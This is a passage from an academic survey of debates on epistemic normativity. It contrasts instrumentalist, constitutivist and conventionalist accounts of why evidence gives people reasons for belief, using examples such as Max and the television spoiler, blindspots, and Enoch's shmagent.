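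Other instrumentalists look for an aim that everybody shares. Richard Foley suggested that everyone may want true beliefs, in a broad enough sense of "want", and Ernest Sosa thinks it at least plausible that, other things being equal, we would prefer any belief of ours to be true. Patrick Bondy, whom Hannon and Woodard quote, calls it "dogmatic and a little bit desperate" to claim that everyone values every true belief. Willoughby adds that people vary in nearly every respect, and some do not even want to go on living. He also points out that most people would rather win at chess than lose, other things being equal, but reasons to win at chess do not seem to bind people the way evidence does.

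Côté-Bouchard tries to avoid this problem by arguing that the shared aim is part of being an agent. He thinks every agent aims to act for genuine reasons, not merely apparent ones, and needs to follow the evidence as a rule to do so. Willoughby doubts that most people have this aim, because they hardly ever mention it but talk constantly about wanting to be rich or healthy. This is not very convincing, since people seldom mention an aim they take for granted. His better objection is that following the evidence promotes Côté-Bouchard's aim only as a rule, so the problems with habits return. For example, Max can act for good reasons without knowing how a television series ends.

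### Collective ends

Perhaps Kelly's opponents should look for the relevant ends in communities rather than individuals. Michelle Dyke proposes that epistemic reasons depend on the aims of the communities people belong to. A community that wants reliable information does better if its members follow the evidence, so Max has a reason to follow it even if he gains nothing himself.

Hannon and Woodard explain in more detail why a community would have such norms, starting, as Williams did, from people's need to pool what they know. If everyone forms beliefs by the same rules, I can trust your conclusion without examining your evidence, because I would have drawn the same conclusion from it. People therefore teach these rules to children, praise those who follow them, and stop trusting those who do not. The practice would not work if people could excuse themselves by saying they did not care about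 the truth, so it is useful to apply the norms to everyone, including those who gain nothing by following them.

This explains well why we criticise Max if he refuses to believe his colleague, but it is less clear why Max should care. In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) argues against Dyke that belonging to a community with some aim does not by itself give a person a reason to promote that aim. Someone who belongs to a community with sexist aims, for example, does not thereby have a reason to pursue them. If Max shares his community's aim, he has a reason, but it comes from his own ends rather than from his membership. If he doesn't share it, Dyke still needs to explain why he has a reason.

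Hannon and Woodard accept this objection and give up the claim that everyone has a reason. They distinguish inescapable norms, which apply to people whatever they want, from strongly categorical norms, which also give people a reason to comply whatever they want. They think epistemic norms are only inescapable, so a person can have no reason to believe something she ought to believe.

Many philosophers find this combination hard to accept. Derek Parfit thought that we cannot criticise people for failing to do what we believe they have no reason to do. Hannon and Woodard answer with Bernard Williams's example of a man who is nasty to his wife and whom no argument could move. We can call him nasty, and regret that he lacks certain reasons, without claiming that he has a reason to be kinder. Likewise, we can call someone lazy or dogmatic without claiming that she has a reason to be otherwise.

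That is a fair defence of the criticism, but it means accepting that the norms have no authority over a person who has no stake in them. *Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?* (2025) examines whether collective goals can explain unconditional authority. Collective goals can explain why a community *treats* its norms as unconditional, but a community could treat rules of dress that way too. Dyke herself has since raised a challenge for most forms of instrumentalism in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame* (2024), based on the fact that blaming people for their beliefs is sometimes warranted, and not merely something that people do.

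### Willoughby's embedded goal

Willoughby thinks instrumentalists should stop trying to show that following the evidence is always useful. In his 2022 paper he claims only that it is useful in a great many ways, to nearly everyone, nearly all the time, and he tries to use this to explain Kelly's intuition.

He lists six ways in which following epistemic norms helps people. It gives them accurate beliefs to act on. It also gives them beliefs that may turn out to matter later. It keeps them in practice for occasions when more is at stake. It is necessary for some common aims, such as deserving other people's trust. It helps them get on with others, since people become uneasy around someone who denies, for example, that there is a cup on the table. And it lets them contribute to groups that need accurate information, such as businesses or research communities. Several of these come from the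 instrumentalists he criticises. He thinks they were wrong to explain every case by a single benefit.

Willoughby compares epistemic norms with advice about health to show how so many changeable benefits could produce a stable reason. A few people want to be healthy for its own sake. Everybody else still has reason to look after their health, because it helps with a career, a marriage, or dunking a basketball. Willoughby calls health an embedded goal, one whose achievement promotes a wide variety of a person's other goals. A man who wants to go for a walk has a reason to put on sunscreen, but loses that reason if he decides to watch television instead. His reason to be healthy survives such changes because it does not depend on any one of his aims.

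Some goals are more deeply embedded than others. Almost everyone today has reason to earn money. A prehistoric woman had no such reason, but she did have reason to gather resources, as almost any creature with goals does. Willoughby thinks that following epistemic norms is among the most deeply embedded goals. An alien who had a variety of aims and acted on its beliefs would have this goal too.

A person can also have an embedded goal without knowing it. A child playing his first game of chess wants to win, so it is in his interest to castle, although he has never heard of castling. This helps answer Mathew Lockard's objection that young children and some animals seem to have rational and irrational beliefs, but can't want their beliefs to be true if they lack the concepts of belief and truth. On Willoughby's account, they don't need to want this, because true beliefs help them get the other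 things they want.

The ordinary Max is then no problem for this view. He has many aims besides avoiding the ending, and Willoughby says that some of them favour believing his colleague, who would feel awkward or insulted if Max refused to. Even if Max does not mind that, he probably minds looking strange, or losing a promotion because of it. A critic would have to remove all of these aims to leave Max with no reason to believe his colleague.

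But these reasons may not be the ones Kelly had in mind. If the colleague were a notorious joker, refusing to believe him might be just as awkward, but Max would have much less reason to think the character died. The awkwardness depends on what the colleague expects, while Max's epistemic reason depends on how reliable the colleague is. Max could also avoid the awkwardness by nodding and keeping his doubts to himself. Willoughby says most people are not good enough at deception to ignore epistemic norms without others noticing. That is true of someone who ignores them regularly, but it is not difficult to nod once.

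Willoughby also considers an idealised Max whose only goal is to believe that the character did not die. Following the evidence does not help this Max achieve that goal, and Willoughby accepts that Max has no epistemic reasons at all. If Max believes "I have no evidence that the character died", he is neither epistemically rational nor epistemically irrational, although in practical terms he is doing exactly what he should. His belief still breaks the norms, but Willoughby denies that this matters in itself.

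Most philosophers would say that even the idealised Max has a reason to believe his colleague. Willoughby thinks they are overusing a good rule of thumb. We tell people to eat vegetables without adding "if you want to be healthy", because almost everyone has reason to be healthy. But someone who is in constant agony, and whose only aim is to end it as soon as possible, has no reason to protect his health. Similarly, we treat evidence as giving everyone a reason to believe because it gives almost everyone such a reason. Nobody has ever met a person with a single goal, so we have never seen the rule fail, and Willoughby thinks we should not trust it when applied to such a person.

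He adds that his opponents have to accept a suspicious coincidence. People learned to value good reasoning because it was useful. If good reasoning also has authority independent of its usefulness, then people were lucky that what they learned to value also deserved to be valued for another reason.

Willoughby's explanation is plausible, but the comparison with health can also count against it. Once we hear about the man in agony, most of us readily agree that he has no reason to eat vegetables, because we see why the rule of thumb does not apply to him. But many philosophers know exactly why believing his colleague is useless to the idealised Max, and still think he has a reason to do it. Willoughby can reply that the habit of deferring to evidence is more deeply ingrained because it has fewer exceptions. That may be true, but then people could still have the intuition whether or not it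 was correct, and the case would give little support to either side.

People with ordinary aims pose a harder problem for Willoughby. Kelly, for example, comes across evidence that Russell was left-handed. He has the embedded goal of following epistemic norms in general, but he may gain nothing by following them about Russell. If he gains nothing, Willoughby must either say that Kelly has no reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, which would make exceptions far more common than Willoughby suggests, or say that the general goal gives Kelly a reason in this case too. The second option is a version of the habit reply, which Willoughby rejects when others use it to find a reason in every case. He can point to a small chance that Kelly will benefit, but that would be a weak reason, and Kelly's evidence seems to give him a strong one.

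### Aims a person should have

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen and Christopher Cowie appeal to the aims a person should have, not only those she has. In Steglich-Petersen's example, someone who uses a chemical lawn treatment has a strong practical reason to find out whether it harms the environment. So evidence that it does gives her a reason to believe it does, even if she would rather not think about it. He holds that evidence alone only makes a belief permissible. Someone with no reason to care whether Russell was left-handed may believe it on good evidence, but she does nothing seriously wrong if she doesn't.

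This makes the reason specific to the question, and so avoids McGrath's seatbelt problem. But McGrath thinks it still gets the strength of some reasons wrong. Suppose the strength of a reason to believe something is the importance of the question multiplied by the probability that the belief is true. If one person's question has importance 8 and their evidence makes an answer 60 per cent likely, their reason to believe it has strength 4.8. A second person, whose question has importance 5 and whose evidence makes an answer 96 per cent likely, has a reason of the same strength. Yet the second person seems to have a much stronger reason to believe their answer.

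Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, studied what non-philosophers think of these cases by surveying 189 Americans and then another 301. Each participant read about someone who comes across good information on a subject that does not interest her. Nancy, for instance, learns from a reliable friend that the official drink of Delaware is milk. In both surveys, about 58 per cent of participants rejected at least one of the conditions that Kelly builds into such cases, most often the condition that the person has no preference for a true belief over a false one. Many people therefore seem to assume that everyone has at least a slight preference for truth, as Sosa suggested.

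Müller and Díaz found that participants who accepted that the person had no such interest or preference, and that her information was reliable, tended to agree with Kelly that she ought to believe the information. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, their average agreement was about 5.5 in the first survey and 5.6 in the second. Participants also rated statements based on the various replies to Kelly. When Müller and Díaz analysed these ratings together, only one statement predicted agreement that she ought to believe the information: that she *should* prefer, or should develop a preference for, believing in line with the available information. In the first survey, statements about bad decisions or further errors later showed no significant correlation with this agreement.

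Müller and Díaz take this as some support for views like Steglich-Petersen's. However, "she should prefer to follow the information" is very close to "she ought to believe what the information supports", so it is not surprising that people who accept one accept the other. Somebody who thinks that evidence gives reasons regardless of anyone's aims would probably accept both. The surveys suggest that non-philosophers share Kelly's intuition, but they do not show whether instrumentalists can explain it.

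The appeal to aims that people should have also makes instrumentalism less simple. If the woman should care about the lawn treatment because she cares about her neighbours' health, her own ends still explain her reason. If she should care regardless of what else she wants, instrumentalists need at least one fact about what is worth wanting, and they lose much of their advantage over Ross.

### People with no reason to follow the evidence

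An instrumentalist who rejects all these attempts to find a universal reason has to say that evidence alone is not enough to give someone a reason for belief. The reader of the register at the Hume memorial has such a reason only if the belief, or her general practice of following the evidence, is useful to her. The instrumentalist can then no longer tell her that she is ignoring a categorical reason.

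How much this matters depends on how many people are in this position. Willoughby, like Hannon and Woodard, thinks there are hardly any, since such a person would need beliefs that never affect her other aims, habits that never spread, and no interest in other people's trust. That seems right about people who ignore evidence in general, but less clearly right about people who ignore it on one subject. Willoughby concedes that people can ignore epistemic norms about politics, religion and public scandals "with seemingly little repercussion". Hannon and Woodard mention an uncle who forms his political beliefs on gut feeling, and people like him are far more common than people with only one goal. If the uncle's friends share his beliefs and his decisions rarely depend on them, he may get more out of his errors than out of the truth.

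An instrumentalist can point out that the uncle's errors hurt other people. If the uncle cares about those people, he has a reason to be more careful. If he doesn't, he might still have a duty to avoid harming them, and so a reason to get his facts right. Willoughby notes that the embedded-goal model is compatible with the view that morality supplies the relevant ends. But then the uncle's reason to follow the evidence rests on a moral reason that he has regardless of what he wants, and many philosophers became instrumentalists to do without reasons of that kind.

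## The view that aiming at truth is part of what belief is

Instrumentalists find it hard to say what is wrong with the uncle's political beliefs if his errors suit him. Constitutivists about belief think they can explain what is wrong without appealing to anyone's interests. On their view, a person who believes a falsehood falls short of a standard that is part of believing, much as a chess player who moves a bishop like a knight breaks a rule that is part of the game. The usual slogan for this view is "belief aims at truth", a phrase that Shackel (2014), in *The Nought Belief Paradox*, traces to a 1973 paper by Bernard Williams. Shackel adds that the slogan is vague, and much of the later debate is about what it could mean.

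### How belief differs from other attitudes

A person can believe, hope, assume or imagine that it is raining. Constitutivists start from some features of belief that the other three attitudes lack.

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". The sentence is not a contradiction, since it could be raining without my believing it, and someone else could truly say so. By contrast, it is not absurd to say "It is raining, but I am imagining that it isn't". So there seems to be a special connection between judging that something is so and believing it.

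The connection between concluding that something is true and believing it can fail. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) describe someone who concludes from her reasoning that her plane won't crash, but finds that she still believes it will. She could truthfully think "The plane will be safe, but I don't believe it". They say that Moore's sentence, of which this is an example, is paradoxical because it expresses irrational thinking, not because nobody could think it.

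People also can't believe things at will. A woman can raise her arm because a friend offers her ten pounds, but she can't start believing that she is in Peru for the same reason. Williams argued that this is not just a limit on human powers, like our inability to blush on demand. Suppose a man could acquire beliefs at will, whether or not they were true, and knew that he could. He could not regard a belief he had just acquired in this way as showing him how things are, since he would know that he could have acquired it however things were. But then he could not regard it as a belief. (He might succeed if he forgot how he had acquired it, and people do change their beliefs indirectly, for example by choosing their newspapers.)

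Shah and Velleman point out that anyone can affirm whatever she likes in her head, and that the thought may even persist. But if she affirms it without regard to whether it is true, she has only told herself a story or made an assumption. She can't believe that a column of figures adds up to 3 because she likes the number 3. If she adds it up and gets 1,234, she does have some choice about whether to believe the result or treat it as a hypothesis until she has checked it.

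Philosophers have paid most attention to a third peculiarity, transparency. When someone wonders whether to believe a claim, she immediately wonders whether it is true. For example, if a president announces that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener deciding whether to believe him has to think about whether Iraq is harbouring them. *Inquiry and Deliberation*, a 2005 blog post, describes an offer of a million dollars for believing that the world is flat. The offer is a good reason to want the belief, but it does not help anyone conclude that the world is flat. Assumptions are different, since a detective can assume that the butler did it just to see what follows.

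Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, argues that truth cannot be an optional aim for believers. If it were, a person who discovered that a claim was true would need a further premise, that it is good to believe what is true, before she could decide to believe it. Nobody seems to need this premise, which is a difficulty for the view that truth guides our beliefs only because we value it, whether for its own sake or for its results. The argument leaves open whether truth is valuable, since it shows only that people do not have to appeal to its value when they decide what to believe.

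### Belief as an attitude regulated for truth

One possible explanation of these facts is that an attitude counts as a belief only if something keeps it in line with the truth. David Velleman defended a view like this in 2000. *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), a seminar handout, sets out his definitions. To accept a claim is to regard it as true, which people also do when they assume or imagine it. A belief is an acceptance that is regulated for truth, meaning that either the person's intention to accept only truths or a mechanism designed to track the truth helps to determine whether she forms, revises or gives up the attitude. Natural selection or education can design such a mechanism, so toddlers and animals can have beliefs without the concept of truth.

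Velleman originally hoped to derive a standard of correctness from his account, which describes how beliefs work but not how they ought to be. If I accept something with the goal of accepting it only if it is true, and it is false, then I have failed at my own goal. But most beliefs are not formed in pursuit of a goal. When McGrath turns and sees his cat on the bookshelf, he believes that it is there without having set out to believe anything. In such cases only the mechanism that regulates the belief is directed at truth, and Shah persuaded Velleman that how a mechanism regulates an attitude does not settle how the attitude ought to be.

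Shah also raised a dilemma about how much control evidence must have over an attitude for it to be a belief. Consider a mother who thinks her son is a gifted pianist, partly because of how he plays and partly because she wants him to be one. If only evidence can influence a belief, then she doesn't believe that he is gifted. But she surely does, and we criticise her for believing it on poor grounds. If evidence needs only some influence, she can have the belief, but transparency becomes hard to explain. When she asks herself whether to believe that he is gifted, she should be able to count the pleasure of believing it alongside the evidence of his playing, but she can't, at least not openly.

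The handout considers several replies Velleman could make. He could say that wishful thinking is always a malfunction in a mechanism designed to respond only to evidence, but this is not very plausible. He could also say that evidence fully controls belief when people deliberate and partly controls it the rest of the time. That looks contrived, and wishes sometimes influence deliberation too, although the person deliberating can't see herself as giving in to them.

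A better reply is that anyone who deliberates about whether to believe something intends to accept it only if it is true. This explains why the mother ignores her own pleasure when she raises the question, and it allows wishes to affect beliefs she never deliberates about. The handout expresses doubt that this intention is always present in deliberation. But it is hard to see how she could deliberate about whether her son is gifted without trying to get the answer right.

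### Belief as an attitude with a standard of correctness

Shah and Velleman prefer to put the standard into the concept of belief. They keep the requirement that truth regulate a belief to some extent, and add that to think of an attitude as a belief is to hold it to the standard of being correct if and only if it is true. They explain transparency in roughly these steps:

1. Someone who deliberates about whether to believe *p* thinks of the attitude she might form as a belief.
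2. So she is already committed to judging that attitude by whether *p* is true.
3. The way to do this is to consider whether *p*.

The mother can still believe wishfully, because she applies the concept of belief only when she thinks of her attitude as a belief. If she never thinks of it that way, the standard need not guide her.

The handout objects that a correct option is not always the one to choose. Moving my bishop to a certain square may be correct in the sense that the rules of chess allow it, but they allow other moves too, so this does not settle whether to make it. Shah and Velleman accept that correctness only permits belief, but reply that someone who deliberates about whether to believe *p* has committed herself to believing it if that would be correct. This may well be right, but then her aim in deliberating explains a good deal of transparency, as a defender of the aim view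 would have said.

Constitutivists also disagree about what sort of standard this is. Shah and Velleman are expressivists about it. They think that someone who applies the standard to an attitude is accepting a norm for that attitude, not reporting a fact about it. They imagine a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary, which might be a belief or a fantasy that spurs her on. They think no fact settles which it is, and she has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth. Ralph Wedgwood, by contrast, is a realist about correctness, and the handout reports that Shah has since become one. Paul Boghossian also thinks that the concept of belief includes a norm of truth. Only a realist version of this norm can serve as an example of a fact about what people ought to do.

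### What the truth norm requires

As Shackel notes, the standard would be trivial if "correct" were just another word for "true". Constitutivists therefore usually restate it in terms of what people ought to believe or may believe. There are three main forms:

- **Obligation:** you ought to believe *p* if and only if *p*.
- **Prohibition:** believe *p* only if *p*, so that if *p* is false, you ought not to believe it.
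- **Permission:** you may believe *p* if and only if *p*.

The norm "You ought to believe *p* only if *p*" can mean merely that nobody has a duty to believe a falsehood, which leaves people free to believe falsehoods. To rule out false beliefs, the norm has to be "You ought not to believe *p* if *p* is false."

The obligation to believe whatever is true is far too demanding, since it would require us to believe every truth about grains of sand. One could limit it to claims that a person is considering, but it would still run into trouble with claims that are true only as long as nobody believes them. Philosophers call these blindspots, and the standard example is "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007) press this problem in *Does thought imply ought?*.

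Suppose the rain has just started and nobody has noticed. The claim that it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining is true, so according to the obligation you ought to believe it. But if you believe it, you believe that it is raining, so somebody believes that it is raining. That makes the claim false, and you no longer ought to believe it. So you can't fulfil this obligation, because you stop having it as soon as you do what it requires. This conflicts even with a very weak version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", according to which you ought to do something only if you could do it while still being obliged to.

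Whiting, in *Should I believe the truth?*, replies that the problem comes from stating the norm as an "ought". If you only *may* believe what is true, nothing requires you to believe the blindspot. Wei (2019), in *The Permissible Norm of Truth and "Ought Implies Can"*, argues that permissions face a similar problem, because you can't use the permission to believe the blindspot if you lose it as soon as you form the belief.

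A norm that only prohibits believing falsehoods handles blindspots better. In *Belief norms and blindspots*, Thomas Raleigh (2013) argues that they do not undermine such a norm. Before you believe the claim about the rain, it is true, so the norm does not forbid believing it. Once you believe it, it becomes false and you have broken the norm. Whether the norm forbids the belief therefore depends on whether you hold it, which is strange, but Raleigh denies that this is a defect. You can always comply by not believing the claim.

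However, the weaker norms make transparency harder to explain. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, think that only the permission is plausible, and that it cannot explain transparency. If I conclude that it is raining, the permission allows me to believe that it is, but it also leaves me free to form no belief. Transparency requires my conclusion to settle whether I believe it. Shah and Velleman can again say that a person who is deliberating has committed herself to believing whatever turns out to be true, but then the norm explains transparency only in combination with her aim.

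### Carr's argument against the truth norm

Jennifer Carr argues in *Against the Truth Norm* that blindspots reveal a much wider problem for the claim that you ought to believe all and only truths, and are not the rare exceptions a constitutivist might hope for. The problem would arise even for someone with unlimited mental powers. Logicians often take "you ought to do X" to mean that you do X in every ideal world, where a world is a complete way things could be. Carr asks which worlds are ideal if the norm is correct.

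Perhaps the ideal worlds are those where you believe all and only the truths of the *actual* world. Suppose the number of visitors to the Hume memorial is even and you don't believe that it is. In the ideal worlds, you believe both that the number is even and that you don't believe it is even. The second belief is false in those worlds because you do believe there that the number is even, so the norm would require you to have a false belief.

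Perhaps instead, in each ideal world, you are omniscient about that world. Then in every ideal world you correctly believe that you are omniscient, so you ought to believe this now, although you know it is false. A defender could say that it is false only because you are not as you ought to be. But some of these ideal worlds have no cats, and in those you would not believe that cats exist. So the norm would not require you to believe that cats exist, although this is the sort of truth it was supposed to cover.

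Carr shows that the obvious repair, making you omniscient while keeping all the other facts the same, is impossible. Suppose certain numbers will win tomorrow's lottery, you will buy a ticket with those numbers if you believe they will win, and you won't buy a ticket. You could be omniscient if any one of these were true, but not if all three were, so making you omniscient requires changing some other facts.

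The next repair is to choose the world most like ours in which you are omniscient. In that world you know how to cure cancer. If you keep the cure to yourself there, you let people die needlessly, so in the actual world you ought to believe that you let people die needlessly. If you tell people there, you ought to believe that you will spread the cure for cancer. If your omniscience there lasts only a moment, you ought to believe that you are about to lose nearly all your beliefs. Presumably all of these beliefs are false, and not because you fail to live up to the truth norm.

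Exempting beliefs about one's own beliefs would not help. Whether a person is secretive or generous, for example, depends partly on what she believes, so the exemption would have to cover many ordinary beliefs. Carr also doesn't think that a norm requiring the most accurate beliefs possible would work. If we hold fixed every fact about the world, including what a person believes, then her actual beliefs are the only ones possible, and everyone satisfies the norm. If we hold fixed only some of the facts, the choice of which ones seems arbitrary.

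The prohibition on false beliefs avoids most of these results, but a person who believes nothing satisfies it. James made much the same complaint about Clifford's rule.

Carr argues by elimination and accepts that her argument is not decisive. It also assumes that the norm must do a lot, including describe an ideal set of beliefs against which to measure all others. A constitutivist who wants only to explain transparency might not need such an ideal. Such a constitutivist could say that each belief is correct if it is true, and make no claim about which beliefs anyone ought to have overall. Carr allows that some sets of beliefs are more valuable than others because they are closer to the truth, but she denies that we ought to maximise this value. A constitutivist who claims only that true beliefs are correct still has to explain why a believer should care about being correct.

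### Philosophers who deny that belief has a norm

Some philosophers think that belief has no norm of its own. David Papineau accepts that natural selection may have given beliefs the function of being true, but denies that anything follows about what people ought to believe. On this view, any duty a juror has to get the facts right comes from what will happen to the defendant, not from the nature of belief.

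Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that a truth norm could not guide anyone. To follow "believe that it is raining only if it is raining", I must first find out whether it is raining. By then I already have a belief about it, which leaves nothing for the norm to guide.

Shah and Velleman consider a similar objection and concede that nobody can aim at truth directly. People follow methods they think lead to the truth, such as proof in mathematics and tests in medicine. One might then leave out truth and say that a belief is correct if the person followed the right methods. Shah and Velleman reply that these methods differ greatly, and that each is relevant to belief because of its connection with truth. That is a good reason to mention truth when explaining why the methods belong together, but a weaker reason to think that anyone ought to use them.

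Those who deny the norm still have to explain transparency. They could appeal to the aim of the person deliberating. Sullivan-Bissett also considers explanations based on the function of belief, which would not need a norm either.

### Enoch's shmagent

David Enoch's best-known objection to constitutivists is that, even if nothing counts as a belief unless it is subject to a standard of truth, this would not give anyone a reason to meet the standard. He first made the objection in 2006 against constitutivists about agency, such as Korsgaard, who try to derive what we ought to do from what it is to be an agent. Korsgaard claims that agents necessarily aim to "constitute" themselves. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks this aim. If he asks "why should I be an agent?", telling him what agents necessarily do does not answer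 his question.

In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) compares the shmagent to someone who moves chess pieces about but has no interest in playing chess. The rules of chess give this person no reason to move a bishop diagonally. If agency is like chess, its rules bind only people who have an independent reason to be agents, and constitutivists can't explain that reason.

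Enoch thought that the same would be true of belief, and Flowerree develops the objection in *Epistemic Schmagency?*. A good knife is sharp because of what a knife is, but someone who uses a knife to spread butter has no reason to sharpen it. Similarly, a false belief may be bad as a belief without giving anyone a reason to get rid of it. Flowerree imagines a woman, Alex, who reads that people with an inflated view of themselves are happier, more successful and better at coping with disappointment, and decides to cultivate this bias. If a constitutivist objects that believers ought to believe the truth, Alex can answer that she would rather be a "schmeliever".

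Constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out of belief as one can opt out of chess. Ferrero, writing about agency, argues that a player can step away from chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but someone who asks whether to be an agent is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A person can stop being an agent by falling asleep or dying, and can even choose to, but she relies on the standards of agency while making that choice, so she can't challenge them from outside.

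Much the same seems true of belief. Alex wants to know whether the bias makes people happier, and if the studies turned out to be fraudulent, she would have a reason to change her plan. She is therefore relying on the standard of truth even when she decides to depart from it. She also can't carry out her plan simply by deliberating about her prospects, because the benefits of confidence are not evidence that she will succeed. She will have to use an indirect method, such as surrounding herself with flatterers.

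But Alex does not need to give up belief altogether. She can adopt something like McGrath's mixed policy, with an exception only for her own talents. She can't avoid being a believer, but this does not show that she should be a good one on every subject.

Flowerree also argues that we can have reason to flout a standard even if we can't escape it. She describes Sam, who suffers from paranoia and thinks the postal service is spying on him. Paranoid thoughts have their own standard, by which the most paranoid thoughts are the best. Even if Sam can't stop having such thoughts, he has no reason to meet this standard, and he should fall as far short of it as he can.

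The comparison is not entirely fair, because Sam can assess his paranoia using his other beliefs, whereas nobody can assess all of her beliefs at once without forming new ones. Still, this shows only that people must use the standard of truth when they ask whether they should care about it. They might be unable to avoid using that standard even if they had no further reason to follow it.

Some constitutivists reject the demand for a further reason. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* defends the view that the norms of agency could have authority even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. In Flowerree's example, a driver who suddenly can't think why she is driving should still keep to the correct side of the road. But the example relies on another reason, which is that she might otherwise kill someone. Horst, in *In Defense of Constitutivism About Epistemic Normativity*,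 also holds that constitutive standards are sometimes enough to generate reasons. Flowerree's own solution is to treat good belief as part of acting well, so that its authority comes from agency and not from belief alone.

Constitutivism explains part of the case of Max and the television series better than instrumentalism does. Once Max considers whether the character died, his colleague's testimony is relevant to the answer, but his hopes for the evening are not. Constitutivists can explain this without showing that the belief serves any of his aims. But suppose a hypnotist offers to remove the belief until Max has watched the repeat. Max is now deciding what to do rather than whether the character died, and the nature of belief alone seems to give him no reason to refuse.

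## The view that truth is a standard with no authority of its own

Some philosophers think that truth is only a standard for judging beliefs, so the hypnotist's offer to Max does not puzzle them. They agree with constitutivists that it is correct for Max to believe his colleague, but deny that correctness by itself gives him any reason to keep the belief. They think that many claims about correct belief are true, so they are not error theorists about epistemic reasons, but they don't think such claims settle what anyone ought to believe.

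### Coffee and club rules

Ernest Sosa compares epistemology to the evaluation of coffee. Enough people care about good coffee to have developed ways of judging it, and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even someone who detests coffee can learn to recognise a good cup. Sosa calls such an area of evaluation a critical domain. Each has a fundamental value, and other things in the domain are good if they serve it. In epistemology the fundamental value is true belief, so good evidence counts in a belief's favour whether or not true beliefs are worth having.

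Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, illustrates the idea with an assassin, for whom a powerful rifle is a better choice than a slingshot even though he shouldn't be killing anyone. Sosa's own example is an expert on guns who comes to abhor them but can still judge a shot better than any enthusiast. The comparison also explains how we can criticize beliefs about trivial matters. If someone glances at his desk and guesses that there are eighteen specks of dust on it, he has formed his belief badly, even if the truth about the dust is worth nothing.

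In 2007 Sosa left open whether truth is good for its own sake. In *La epistemología*, Sosa (2026) concludes that it is not, and that this makes epistemology fundamentally different from ethics. A person who acts well is trying to do what is right, so her goal already matters morally. A person who tries to answer a question aims only to get the true answer, and many true answers are worthless unless someone is curious about them or has another reason to want them. Sosa imagines a man who obsessively checks that he still exists. Each time he gains the most certain knowledge anyone can have, but he deserves hardly any intellectual credit for it.

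Allan Hazlett holds that epistemic norms are like the rules of a club, a view he calls a form of conventionalism. A club might forbid its members to eat peas with a spoon, and the only justification for the rule might be that the club has adopted it. Likewise, people have adopted the rule that they should believe only what the evidence supports. Hazlett turned to this view because he found the arguments for the real value of truth unconvincing, partly because of evidence that some kinds of true belief regularly make people worse off.

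The encyclopedia objects that believers, unlike the members of a club, can't change their rules by a vote. But English speakers can't vote to make "goed" the past tense of "go" either, even though only convention makes "went" correct. A more serious difficulty is that most conventions could have been very different, whereas it is hard to imagine a society whose members believed whatever their evidence counted against, if only because they would soon starve. Hazlett could agree that this is why every society has adopted roughly the same rule. The rule would then be much less arbitrary than the one about peas, but its usefulness, rather than any authority of its own, would explain why people should care about it.

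### The game of belief

Maguire and Woods (2020), in *The Game of Belief*, work out in more detail how a standard can be real and still lack authority. Suppose a woman is playing chess, and a passer-by threatens to punch her on the nose if she advances her knight, which is her strongest move. Chess has no standard for weighing a better position against a sore nose, so she has to ask how much the move would improve her chances of winning and how much winning matters. She should take the punch if she is playing for the world championship, but make a different move if she is passing the time with a friend.

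In a grislier version, people die every time the chess player moves. Better moves kill more people, and even more will die if she stops playing. She also hates chess. She ought to play the worst moves she can find. The good moves are still good by the standards of chess, but there is no reason to play them.

Maguire and Woods therefore distinguish normative reasons from authoritative ones. Chess reasons are normative because they favour some moves over others, players can offer them as advice, and a player who ignores them can be criticised as a player. An authoritative reason helps explain what someone "just plain ought" to do, which is the second "ought" in "According to chess I ought to advance the knight, but ought I to?" Maguire and Woods conjecture that the authoritative reasons are exactly the practical ones. They don't say what makes a reason practical, so unlike instrumentalists,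 they can allow practical reasons that don't depend on a person's own ends.

They think beliefs work the same way. Suppose a woman has to cut one of two wires, and her evidence strongly suggests that cutting the green one will blow up the building. Someone offers her fifty dollars not to believe this. The money weighs against her practical reason to be right about the wires, and that reason is far stronger. The money does not weigh against her evidence, which determines only what it would be correct to believe. Now suppose she can't reach the wires, and someone will blow up the building if she has the correct belief about the green one, but not otherwise. The same belief is still correct, but now she ought not to have it.

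On this account, if Max somehow avoided believing his colleague, he would be open to epistemic criticism, but he would not lack any belief that he just plain ought to have. Bradley (2023), in *Reasons for Belief in Context*, has another way to respect both intuitions. He thinks words like "ought" are always relative to a goal, so people who seem to disagree about Max may have different goals in mind, such as believing truly or enjoying the evening. Maguire and Woods think there is a further question about what Max ought to believe when both goals are taken into account.

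They also describe a nervous speaker on live television who sees important members of the audience yawning. If she concludes that her talk is going badly, she will fail utterly, so it seems she ought not to believe it. But someone who thinks that evidence provides a modest authoritative reason could agree, because the example shows only that practical reasons can outweigh evidence.

The passer-by who reads the register at the Hume memorial is a better test, since she has nothing to gain or lose. Maguire and Woods say that if there is no practical reason to prefer the correct belief, a person has no more authoritative reason to hold it than to hold the opposite one. Many people will find this hard to accept. The account leaves open that everyone always has a small practical reason to believe correctly, but anyone who relied on that reason would be moving towards the view that true belief is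 good for its own sake.

Selim Berker raises a different problem. Suppose a woman would find it very painful to believe that her partner is unfaithful, and slightly painful to suspend judgement. She also has a mild practical reason to be accurate. If the evidence is evenly balanced, suspending judgement is correct, and her reason to be accurate may outweigh the slight pain of doing so. If the evidence of infidelity then becomes strong, believing it is correct but too painful. Suspending judgement is no longer correct, and may no longer be accurate enough to be worth the discomfort. So she may now be permitted to believe that her partner is faithful because she has more evidence that he is not.

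Maguire and Woods accept that their view can have this result. They say that more evidence against a claim can never make it *epistemically* permissible to believe it, and that the result seems absurd because people confuse what is epistemically permissible to believe with what they ought to believe overall. The reply is fair as far as consistency goes, but the woman's situation still seems odd if one asks what she should believe rather than what would comfort her.

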